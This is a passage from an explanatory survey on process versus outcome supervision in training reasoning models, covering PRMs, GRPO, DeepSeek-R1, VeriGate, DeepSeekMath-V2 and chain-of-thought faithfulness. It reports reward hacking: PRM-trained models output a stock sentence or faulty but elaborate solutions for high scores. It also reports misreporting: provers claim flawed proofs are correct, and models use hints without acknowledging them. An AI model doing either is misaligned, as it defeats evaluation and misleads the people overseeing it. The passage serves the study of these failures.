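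In the experiments below, one version of the model learned from full solutions written by people, which is a form of process supervision. Other versions were given only five of those solutions, as examples in the prompt. They generated their own solutions, and the researchers trained them on the ones that reached the right answer or that an ORM scored highest, then repeated the cycle. In every case the system sampled 96 solutions to each test problem and chose among them by a plain vote or a vote weighted by a reward model.

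| Training data | Vote | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Plain | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Plain | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own solutions with right answers | Weighted by ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Weighted by ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Weighted by PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Own solutions chosen by ORM | Weighted by ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |

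Testing only final answers would miss most of the difference between the two training methods. With a plain vote, their final-answer accuracy differs by only 1.2 points. But the model trained on right answers gets both the answer and the reasoning right about 61% of the time, compared with about 69% for the model trained on human solutions. These percentages are the share of right answers multiplied by the share of those with sound reasoning.

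The trace errors are rough estimates. Two people rated each solution, and for the model trained on right answers with a plain vote, trace error is 7.9% if both raters must agree that a step is wrong and 31.7% if one is enough. The model trained on human-written solutions does better by either rule, at 4.8% and 18.0%.

These results favour human-written solutions more clearly than they favour step labels. Replacing the ORM with a PRM lowered trace error only from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference well within the noise. When the researchers then trained the model with each kind of reward model, trace error was 3.4% with the ORM and 3.8% with the PRM.

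The ORM did so well because it had apparently learned to check steps, although it was trained only on whether final answers were correct. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps usually lead to wrong answers, whereas in other fields bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome.

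The researchers also let the system decline to answer when the reward model's score was low. Declining 30% of the questions cut final-answer error on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%, and declining half cut it to 1.5%. These rates were measured on only one kind of problem. On pre-algebra questions from another dataset, without the option to decline, every model got 60% to 70% wrong, regardless of the kind of supervision.

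### Step labels on a larger scale

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on trial questions, so even this data contains errors.

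Most of the solutions labellers saw were "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each, so the labels corrected its errors. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

The researchers trained a PRM based on GPT-4 and had it choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of them, well ahead of an ORM and of voting, and its lead grew when there were more solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and voting 61.3%. Current models are far stronger, so only the comparison between methods still matters.

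That comparison was not quite fair, because the PRM and the ORM had learned from different solutions. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with much smaller models. They used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained new reward models on identical solutions with three forms of supervision. If the large PRM judges the lucky solution of 7 × 26 correctly, it would get these labels:

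| Form of supervision | Label for the lucky solution |
|---|---|
| Outcome, from checking the final answer | Right |
| Outcome, from the large PRM | Wrong, because it contains a wrong step |
| Process, from the large PRM | Right, right, wrong (and nothing after that) |

Each new reward model then chose the best of 500 solutions to each test problem. Step labels gave the best results, whether the training set contained one solution per problem or 200. Outcome labels from the large PRM came next, and labels from checking the final answer came last.

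This ranking separates two of the reasons for process supervision. Both forms of outcome supervision give one label per solution and differ mainly in whether they count lucky solutions as right, so the gap between them shows the benefit of not rewarding luck. The large PRM's outcome labels and step labels both reject lucky solutions, but only the step labels show where the mistake is, so the gap between those two shows the benefit of locating the error. Both benefits were clear. However, the labels came from a model, and locating an error may be less useful when the labels are noisier than this model's.

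The results also fit those of Uesato and colleagues, who had labels for only 1,560 solutions. In the controlled experiment, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better when the amounts were equal.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* did not test process-supervised reinforcement learning, although it is often cited as evidence for it. The researchers used the process reward model (PRM) only to select among finished solutions, and deliberately did not train the generator by reinforcement learning. They therefore did not test their argument that process supervision makes models safer by rewarding acceptable reasoning. According to Liu and colleagues, the advantage of PRMs is less clear in reinforcement learning, where models can learn to exploit errors in the step scores.

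### Could final answers be enough?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from final answers does not need vastly more data than learning from step labels. They compare two datasets of the same solutions, one that records a reward for every step and one that records only the total. Their method looks for a step-reward function whose values add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals across the whole dataset, then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the completed data. Similarly, a shopper could work out the price of each item from receipts that show only totals, given enough receipts and varied baskets.

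For a dataset of n solutions with H steps each, the theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating any policy's average total reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(M/δ) / n).

Here M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The bound grows polynomially rather than exponentially with solution length. Doubling the number of steps requires at most eight times as many solutions.

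The coverage assumption is that C is not too large. C is the largest ratio, across all combinations of situation and action, of how often the policy under evaluation reaches that combination to how often the policy that produced the data did. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. If the old policy chose at random and the new one always takes the first option, C is 2. Comparing whole solutions would give a ratio of 2^20, or about a million, because the old policy produced the new one's exact sequence only about once in a million attempts. Jia and colleagues' main result is that the smaller number is enough even when the data contain only total rewards.

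Language models don't fit this example well. A model's situation at each token is the entire text so far, so different texts never lead back to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes essentially the ratio for whole solutions, which can be enormous. Outcome supervision may still be almost as good as process supervision in that case, but only because the theory guarantees little for either.

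The theorem also requires data collected in advance, while reasoning models usually learn from solutions they write during training. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learning from data collected during training and finds problems that are easy to learn when each step receives a reward, but not when only the total reward is given at the end.

The theorem also doesn't help with lucky reasoning, because it assumes that the total is the sum of the true step rewards. If those rewards measure whether each step is right, the lucky solution of 7 × 26 has a total of 2 out of 4, while a perfect solution has 4. A check of the final answer gives both solutions a 1, so it doesn't supply the totals that the theorem requires. If the true reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, the theorem applies, but the two solutions are then equally good by that measure.

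Jia and colleagues have a second result, about using automatic step scores as rewards in training. One option is to reward each step with the chance of success after it, which is what Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate. Another is to reward only the change in that chance, called the advantage. Suppose the chance is 0.5 at the start of two solutions and then develops as follows:

| | Chance of success after each step | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
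|---|---|---|---|
| Solution that ends wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| Solution that ends right | 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 1 | 2.4 | +0.5 |

Adding up the chances of success after each step favours the solution that fails, because it looked promising for longer. Adding up the changes in that chance favours the solution that succeeds, because the total is always the final result minus the starting chance. Jia and colleagues prove in general that rewarding this change, called the advantage, leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to a much worse policy.

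For the same reason, the advantage can't penalize an error that happens to cancel an earlier one. In the example of 7 × 26, writing 7 × 6 = 48 lowers the chance of a right answer from 1 to 0.125 and earns −0.875. The false sum 140 + 48 = 182 then raises that chance back to 1 and earns +0.875, the highest reward of any step.

Jia and colleagues' work gives practitioners a reason not to assume that human step labels are necessary when only the final answer matters and someone can check it. They suggest that where outcome supervision has done worse, the training algorithms are probably at fault, but their theorem does not show that current algorithms close the gap. The theorem compares the trained model with the best policy available to it, so it does not limit how often the model is wrong. If the best available dose checker gives a wrong verdict on 5% of prescriptions, even a method that fully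 meets the theorem's conditions will produce a checker that is wrong at least that often.

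## What happens when step scores are used to train a model?

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the model that writes the solutions, which doesn't happen when a reward model only chooses among finished ones. Every update makes high-scoring text more likely, whatever the reason for the high score. A PRM that is good at picking the best of many solutions can therefore still be a bad source of training rewards.

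### One round of training

Most of the experiments on this question use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Bista's earlier example, with four solutions to one problem, used this kind of update. The current model writes a group of answers to a question, and a program scores them. The program then normalises each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage, A. The update makes tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then answers the next question.

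The advantage here measures how an answer compares with the rest of its group, whereas the one in Jia and colleagues' theorem measures how much a step changes the chance of success. Proximal policy optimization, the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a second model to predict the reward from each point in the text. That model is usually about as large as the first, so using a group average instead saves a lot of memory.

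Two limits keep each update small. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The update maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD.

The clip function sets any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, making a token more than 20% more likely than before brings no further gain in the objective. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

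With outcome rewards, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the two attempts at 7 × 26 from the previous section form a group, every step of the lucky solution gets +1, and every step of the attempt that fails only at the final addition gets −1.

Step scores enter when the program scores the answers. In the version in *DeepSeekMath*, a PRM scores each step, and the program normalises all the step scores in the group together. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. If the PRM judges every step correctly, the two attempts get these values:

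| Step | Lucky solution: score | Advantage | Other attempt: score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 2 = 14 | 1 | −1.03 | 1 | +1.03 |
| 14 × 10 = 140 | 1 | −1.81 | 1 | +0.26 |
| 7 × 6 = 48, or 42 | 0 | −2.58 | 1 | −0.52 |
| Final addition | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −1.29 |

The update now discourages the false product 48 five times as strongly as the true product 42. The credit is still imprecise, because each step's credit also depends on the steps after it. For example, 14 × 10 = 140 is correct in both attempts, but the update makes it less likely overall.

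Adding up later scores also rewards padding. Suppose the second attempt had opened with two true but irrelevant statements, such as "7 is a whole number" and "26 is a whole number", and the PRM had marked both as correct. The first would get an advantage of +1.75, the highest of any step in the group. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that process feedback can lead to overly long or unnecessary reasoning unless developers pair it with constraints on the whole solution.

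Outcome rewards have a different weakness, which is that they often teach nothing. If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G answers is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, there is a 92% chance that eight sampled answers will all be wrong. *VeriGate* measured how often this happened with a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. After one pass through the training problems with outcome rewards, all of the model's sampled answers were still wrong on 39.9% of problems from MATH and 78.2% of problems from a harder collection. Step scores could still tell better attempts from worse ones on these problems, which is the main practical reason to use them in training.

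### DeepSeek-R1: no step scores

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without step scores, using rewards based on simple rules. A program compared the model's final answers to math problems with the known answers and ran the model's code on a set of tests. A second reward, weighted equally, depended only on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and training ran for 10,400 steps.

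During reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although neither behavior was directly rewarded. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the original model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, along with some answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened behaviors the model already had, but it did so without step scores.

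This is strong evidence that large gains don't require step scores when a program can check the answers, though it applies less clearly to small models. The same team first tried 7- and 16-billion-parameter models and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. They attribute this to the models' limited capacity, since longer responses tended to become repetitive. Groups with no right answers would also have limited what such models could learn.

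DeepSeek's engineers tried PRMs as well and gave three reasons for rejecting them:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- The model being trained learns to exploit the PRM. Retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

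The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that process reward models (PRMs) were useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It also cautions that these failed attempts don't show that the approach can't work. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the attempts, so its account is better read as the judgement of experienced engineers than as a measured comparison.

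The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through more training stages than R1-Zero, and some of its rewards did come from learned models. These scored helpfulness and safety on general requests, where no program can check the answer. The engineers used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero had mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, so the engineers also rewarded DeepSeek-R1 for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered accuracy.

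### Why a scorer that works can stop working

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it as a gap between the true value of an output, which developers can't observe directly, and the reward they use in its place. Both usually rise early in training. Hacking begins when further training raises the reward while the true value falls.

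The gap tends to widen during training because the model's texts become less and less like the ones the scorer learned from, so the scorer has to extrapolate. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that, with a vocabulary of V tokens, a scorer can be trained on only a tiny fraction of the V^H possible texts of length H. *DeepSeekMath* tried to remedy this by repeatedly retraining the scorer on the model's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

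A PRM may also fail to measure whether the steps are valid. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, sampled solutions to mathematics and coding problems and had people judge the steps separately from the answers, with help from automatic checks. They scored the same solutions with outcome rewards and with two PRMs, including one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. The scores followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning scored about as well as good solutions, and sound reasoning with a slip at the end scored almost as badly as solutions that were wrong throughout. If this holds more widely, training on a PRM may reinforce flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, much as an outcome reward does.

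### Altered solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how PRMs respond to altered solutions and then trained models on the PRMs' scores. The first test used two PRMs, each with 7 billion parameters. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen's checks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score. They had GPT-4o make harmless or harmful changes to existing solutions or their questions, then measured how much the score changed on a scale from 0 to 1.

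| Change | Average effect on Qwen's score | Average effect on Skywork's score |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of wording had little effect on either PRM's scores, as they should. The scores from Qwen's PRM changed sharply with altered numbers and, on average, with false assumptions, although many solutions with a false assumption kept nearly their full score. The scores from Skywork's PRM hardly changed with false assumptions.

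Some of these failures are less serious than they look. In one example, the added text assumed that two numbers were both greater than 20, which might not affect any later step. A PRM that checks for wrong steps can also identify many of them without access to the question. Tiwari and colleagues also tested solutions paired with unrelated questions, but the results are unclear. They describe Skywork's PRM as better than Qwen's at detecting the mismatch, but their averages show a larger drop for Qwen's.

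### Training on a PRM alone

For the second test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024. They used GRPO with a PRM's score as the only reward and tracked accuracy separately. They summarise the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two PRMs failed in different ways.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork's PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4% because the model had learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero because the model answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a PRM that penalizes only errors would not lower its score.

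The researchers then measured how much of the gain under Skywork's PRM came from style. They had the trained model answer problems from AIME 2025, reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics, and scored them again. The untrained model's solutions averaged 0.246, the trained model's 0.641, and the reworded ones 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 that training had added, or 43%.

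The remaining 57% of the gain survived rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, since the model was still wrong on nearly every problem it trained on. In the earlier test, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the score of Skywork's larger PRM by just 0.02 on average, so a developer who ran only that test might conclude that style was no longer a problem. The two results come from PRMs of different sizes and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that training can lead a model to wordings that affect the score even when ordinary rewording has little effect.

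The experiment was also a hard case for PRMs. AIME problems are very difficult for a model of this size, so it rarely wrote a correct solution that the update could reinforce. It trained on only one year's problems, with no outcome reward to counteract the PRM's mistakes.

*VeriGate* reports a milder result under easier conditions. The researchers trained two Qwen models on MATH problems and tested them on six sets of mathematics questions. They compared a plain outcome reward with a reward equal to the product of the step scores from the same Qwen PRM. The model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged only 10.0% accuracy with the PRM reward, against 24.8% with the outcome reward. The model with 7 billion parameters averaged 40.9% with the PRM reward and 42.0% with the outcome reward. Size may not fully explain the difference between the models, because the researchers trained only a small set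 of added parameters in the larger one, which may have limited how much training could change it.

### Letting the answer check go first

If a program can check the final answer, developers can reserve step scores for cases where that check doesn't distinguish between the model's answers. *VeriGate* uses ordinary GRPO with outcome rewards when a group of answers includes both right and wrong ones, and switches to step scores when every answer is wrong. When every answer is right, it doesn't use step scores because there is nothing to correct.

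For each step in a group of wrong answers, the program adds up the PRM's scores from that step to the end of the solution, then normalises these sums. The next table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over the six test sets under several rewards.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Outcome only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6 |
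| Product of step scores, on every problem | 10.0 |
| Separate step scores, on every problem | 21.7 |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| Separate step scores, only when all answers are wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups matters most, raising accuracy by 16.7 points for the product and 6.1 points for separate scores. With this restriction, crediting steps separately adds only 1.1 points over giving the whole solution a single PRM score. The results therefore support restricting the PRM more strongly than they support step-level credit.

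The headline figures also make the total gain look larger than it is. *VeriGate* reports improvements of about 20% for the small model and 12% for the larger one, but these are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the improvements over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6. On AIME, the larger model went from 6.67% to 10%. That is one more problem solved out of 30, but it counts as a 50% improvement in the relative average. Against Dr. GRPO, the small model's advantage is only 1.2 points.

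The gate does limit the harm that a bad PRM can do. The PRM only compares answers that are all wrong, so it can never make the update prefer a wrong answer to a right one. But the PRM is least accurate on problems where every answer is wrong. In *VeriGate*, its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 and much less well on harder collections, where many correct solutions got low scores.

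The researchers also offer a proof that their advantages are harder to exploit. If a trick shifts or rescales all the sums for a problem equally, the normalised values stay the same. This is true, but it covers few realistic tricks. A stock phrase that raised every step's score by 0.1 would add 0.4 to the sum at the first of four steps and only 0.1 at the last. This unequal shift would change the advantages.

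Scoring solutions with a second PRM gives better evidence of whether a model has hacked the first. On hard problems, the researchers rated the trained models' solutions with the PRM used in training and with Math-Shepherd's PRM, which was not. Training on the product of step scores gave an average of 0.51 from the training PRM and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's, while the gated method gave 0.20 and 0.14. Accuracy was under 2% with both methods, so the higher score from the training PRM reflected that PRM's biases. Developers without reliable answers to check against could use this kind of test to spot possible hacking, at least if the two PRMs have different weaknesses.

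### Where step scores helped

PRM rewards did best on problems where outcome rewards had failed. *VeriGate* describes an experiment with 2,969 MATH problems on which the small model had got every sampled answer wrong, even after one round of ordinary training. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these problems scored 20.0% on MATH-500 with outcome rewards, 36.4% with the product of step scores and 35.0% with the gated method.

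Part of this gap probably exists because outcome-only training made the model worse when the problems gave it almost nothing to learn from. The same model had reached 39.8% when trained with outcome rewards on the full set of MATH problems. So training on hard problems worked much better with step scores than with outcome rewards, but still no better than using outcome rewards on the full set, which included easier problems.

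Another controlled comparison from 2026, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, avoided the weaknesses of a learned scorer by checking the model's steps against a known reasoning trace. The reward gave a weight of λ to how well the steps matched the trace and a weight of 1 − λ to the final answer. With λ at zero, performance on abductive problems, which ask for the explanation behind a set of observations, fell below its level before reinforcement learning. Setting λ to 0.2 was enough to restore and stabilise it. This happened with both training mixtures tested.

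A fixed mixture worked less well with a PRM. *VeriGate* added a weighted outcome reward to every PRM step score, but raising the weight did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the different results is the source of the step scores. A comparison with a known trace is much harder to exploit than a PRM. But the comparison needs problems whose correct steps are already known, and it may mark down a good solution that takes another route.

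### Rewards for whole proofs

Checking final answers doesn't help when the task is to prove a theorem, because the statement is given and only the reasoning can be right or wrong. In November 2025, DeepSeek returned to learned rewards for this purpose. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on scores from a learned verifier that reads proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier scores whole proofs, so this isn't strictly process supervision, but the reward does depend on the quality of the reasoning.

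The verifier lists the faults it finds and gives a grade of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Its training began with proofs that mathematicians had graded. If the expert's grade was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier's reward was

1 − |s′ − s|.

Under this reward, the verifier could still receive the full reward for grading a flawed proof correctly while reporting faults that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the grade, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by this second score. The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. However, the meta-verifier produced those quality scores, so they are not independent evidence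 of improvement.

The model that writes the proofs must also assess them. Without training for this, it tended to label its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's grade plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. The self-assessment score is high if the model predicts the verifier's grade and gives genuine reasons.

If the model gives good reasons for its assessment of its own proof, it receives a reward of 1 for a perfect proof that it recognises as perfect. For a fatally flawed proof, it receives 0.24 if it admits the flaw and 0 if it claims success. For a proof graded 0.5, it receives 0.62 for an honest assessment and 0.50 for claiming the proof is perfect. The model therefore always gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and a still higher reward for fixing the flaw before finishing.

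As the model improved, the researchers kept retraining the verifier on its new proofs. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults it reported. If enough of the reports that gave the lowest grade were confirmed, the proof got that grade. If no run found a real fault, the proof got a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them. In the last two rounds, this procedure completely replaced human grading.

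The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, which makes the results much more convincing than the comparisons with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems. The researchers scored those comparisons with their own verifier, which they had also trained the model to score well on.

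This success weakens the third of DeepSeek's earlier objections, that models inevitably game a learned scorer. The new system kept the scorer up to date, checked its reasons as well as its grades, and used a lot of computation for judging. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator that adapt to each other can come to share blind spots instead of removing them, and this concern still applies. The mathematicians' grades show that shared blind spots had not ruined the proofs in these competitions, but the grades cover at most a few dozen problems.

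The competition scores also don't isolate the effect of the reward, because some of the success came from search. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. A proof that passes can still be wrong, because the same model runs every check and can miss the same fault each time. A formal proof checker would remove that risk, but it requires the proof to be written in a formal language.

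### What is known about the leading models

DeepSeek has published many details of how it trained these models, including its reward formulas and the number of answers per question. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear not to have published comparable details for their flagship models, so it is unclear whether step scores form part of the reward, where any such scores come from, and how the developers keep the models from exploiting them.

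Indirect evidence doesn't settle whether a model was trained with step rewards. OpenAI has had the human step labels of PRM800K since 2023, but Lightman and colleagues used the resulting PRM only to select answers. Long, careful chains full of checks don't indicate step rewards either, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write them when its only rewards were for the final answer and the format.

When a vendor tells a hospital that its dose checker uses process supervision, the vendor could mean that a PRM picks among finished verdicts or that it trained the model on step scores. In the second case, the hospital should ask whether anything other than the PRM checked the verdicts during training. It should also ask how accurate the checker is on cases with known answers, since the models that Tiwari and colleagues trained earned excellent step scores while getting almost everything wrong.

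## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

If a hospital can't find out how its dose checker was trained, a pharmacist could instead read the checker's reasoning and approve the verdict if the steps looked sound. Many researchers treat chains of thought this way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) sampled papers on chain of thought and found that about a quarter presented it as a way to interpret models. Among medical papers, the share was 38% (16 of 42).

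Checking the steps verifies the answer only if the answer follows from them. Whether the steps are valid is a separate question from whether they caused the answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

A complete, valid proof supports its conclusion however the model found it. If a model correctly works through 7 × 26 line by line, the working shows that 182 is right, even if the model had memorised the product and didn't use those lines to get it. A faithful chain accurately records how the model reached its answer, but that record can include a mistake, such as looking up the wrong handbook entry.

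Most reasoning about prescriptions is not a complete proof. Suppose the checker writes that a dose is acceptable because it is within the usual range for a child of this weight and kidney function. The summary is plausible, but the pharmacist has to trust that the checker compared the dose with the right range. If the checker instead based its verdict on a note in the record that a consultant had approved the dose, the summary does not support that verdict.

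A model writes its reasoning before its answer, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that this order doesn't mean the reasoning caused the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the reasoning to be sufficient (knowing it reduces uncertainty about the answer), necessary (changing it changes the answer) and complete (it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer). The consultant's note violates completeness because it influences the answer without going through the written steps.

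### Hints that go unmentioned

In April 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on this kind of omission, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As the Canadian research institute Amii explains in *Unreliable narrators* (2026), the model answers the same question twice, once with a hint and once without. If the answer changes, the hint must have influenced the model, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

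The researchers used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA with six kinds of hint, which Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*. Some hints cited an expert's opinion or an answer the model had supposedly given before. Others revealed an answer through a visual pattern, the question's metadata, the grading system or unauthorised access to the answer key. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

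Anthropic's researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning with outcome rewards made the reasoning more faithful. Faithfulness improved modestly at first, then levelled off. Pan and colleagues conclude in their survey of reward modelling that more training of this kind is not enough. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. An outcome reward is the same for a right answer whether or not the chain of thought shows how the model reached it.

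Later work gives no reason to expect that training for accuracy will also make reasoning faithful. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning became more verifiable and more causally important during reinforcement learning if supervised training came first, but concludes that outcome rewards alone can't ensure this. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning often made reasoning less faithful in models that handle both images and text. It also reports that when only right answers with consistent reasoning earned credit, training collapsed onto shortcuts.

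Acknowledgement rates depend a great deal on how they are measured. Young repeated the hint experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Even on the same 10,276 responses, the overall rate was 69.7% with one automatic judge and 82.6% with another method.

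How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint: 79.4% of the time for unauthorised access, 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for their own supposed earlier answer. The last figure may be too low, because that hint changed only about 11% of answers, and any that would have changed without it count as unacknowledged. The result for expert opinion is more worrying for a hospital, where patient records are full of senior doctors' views.

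A nurse who sees only the final response would learn even less. Young searched for words that refer to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced a computation spread across a whole network. They tested three small models and found that many chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. For example, replacing the chain with three dots often changed the answer, so the chain had influenced it. Across 16 sampled chains, one Gemma model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once. The other two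 models stayed below 50%, and extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks.

Their objection is sound about what "unfaithful" should mean, but it doesn't help the pharmacist much, who reads one chain and needs to know whether the consultant's note decided the verdict. The pharmacist can't learn that from an incomplete account any more than from a false one.

### Opposite questions and illogical shortcuts

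Hint experiments add an influence that ordinary prompts may not contain. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem without adding hints. They asked models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", where exactly one of the two answers should be yes.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When the places were swapped, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each argument looks reasonable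 alone, but no single rule about geography could have produced both.

The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general tendency to answer yes or no to that type of question. In the version of the paper revised for a 2026 conference, the rates range from 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on to 13% for GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%. Earlier versions reported 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

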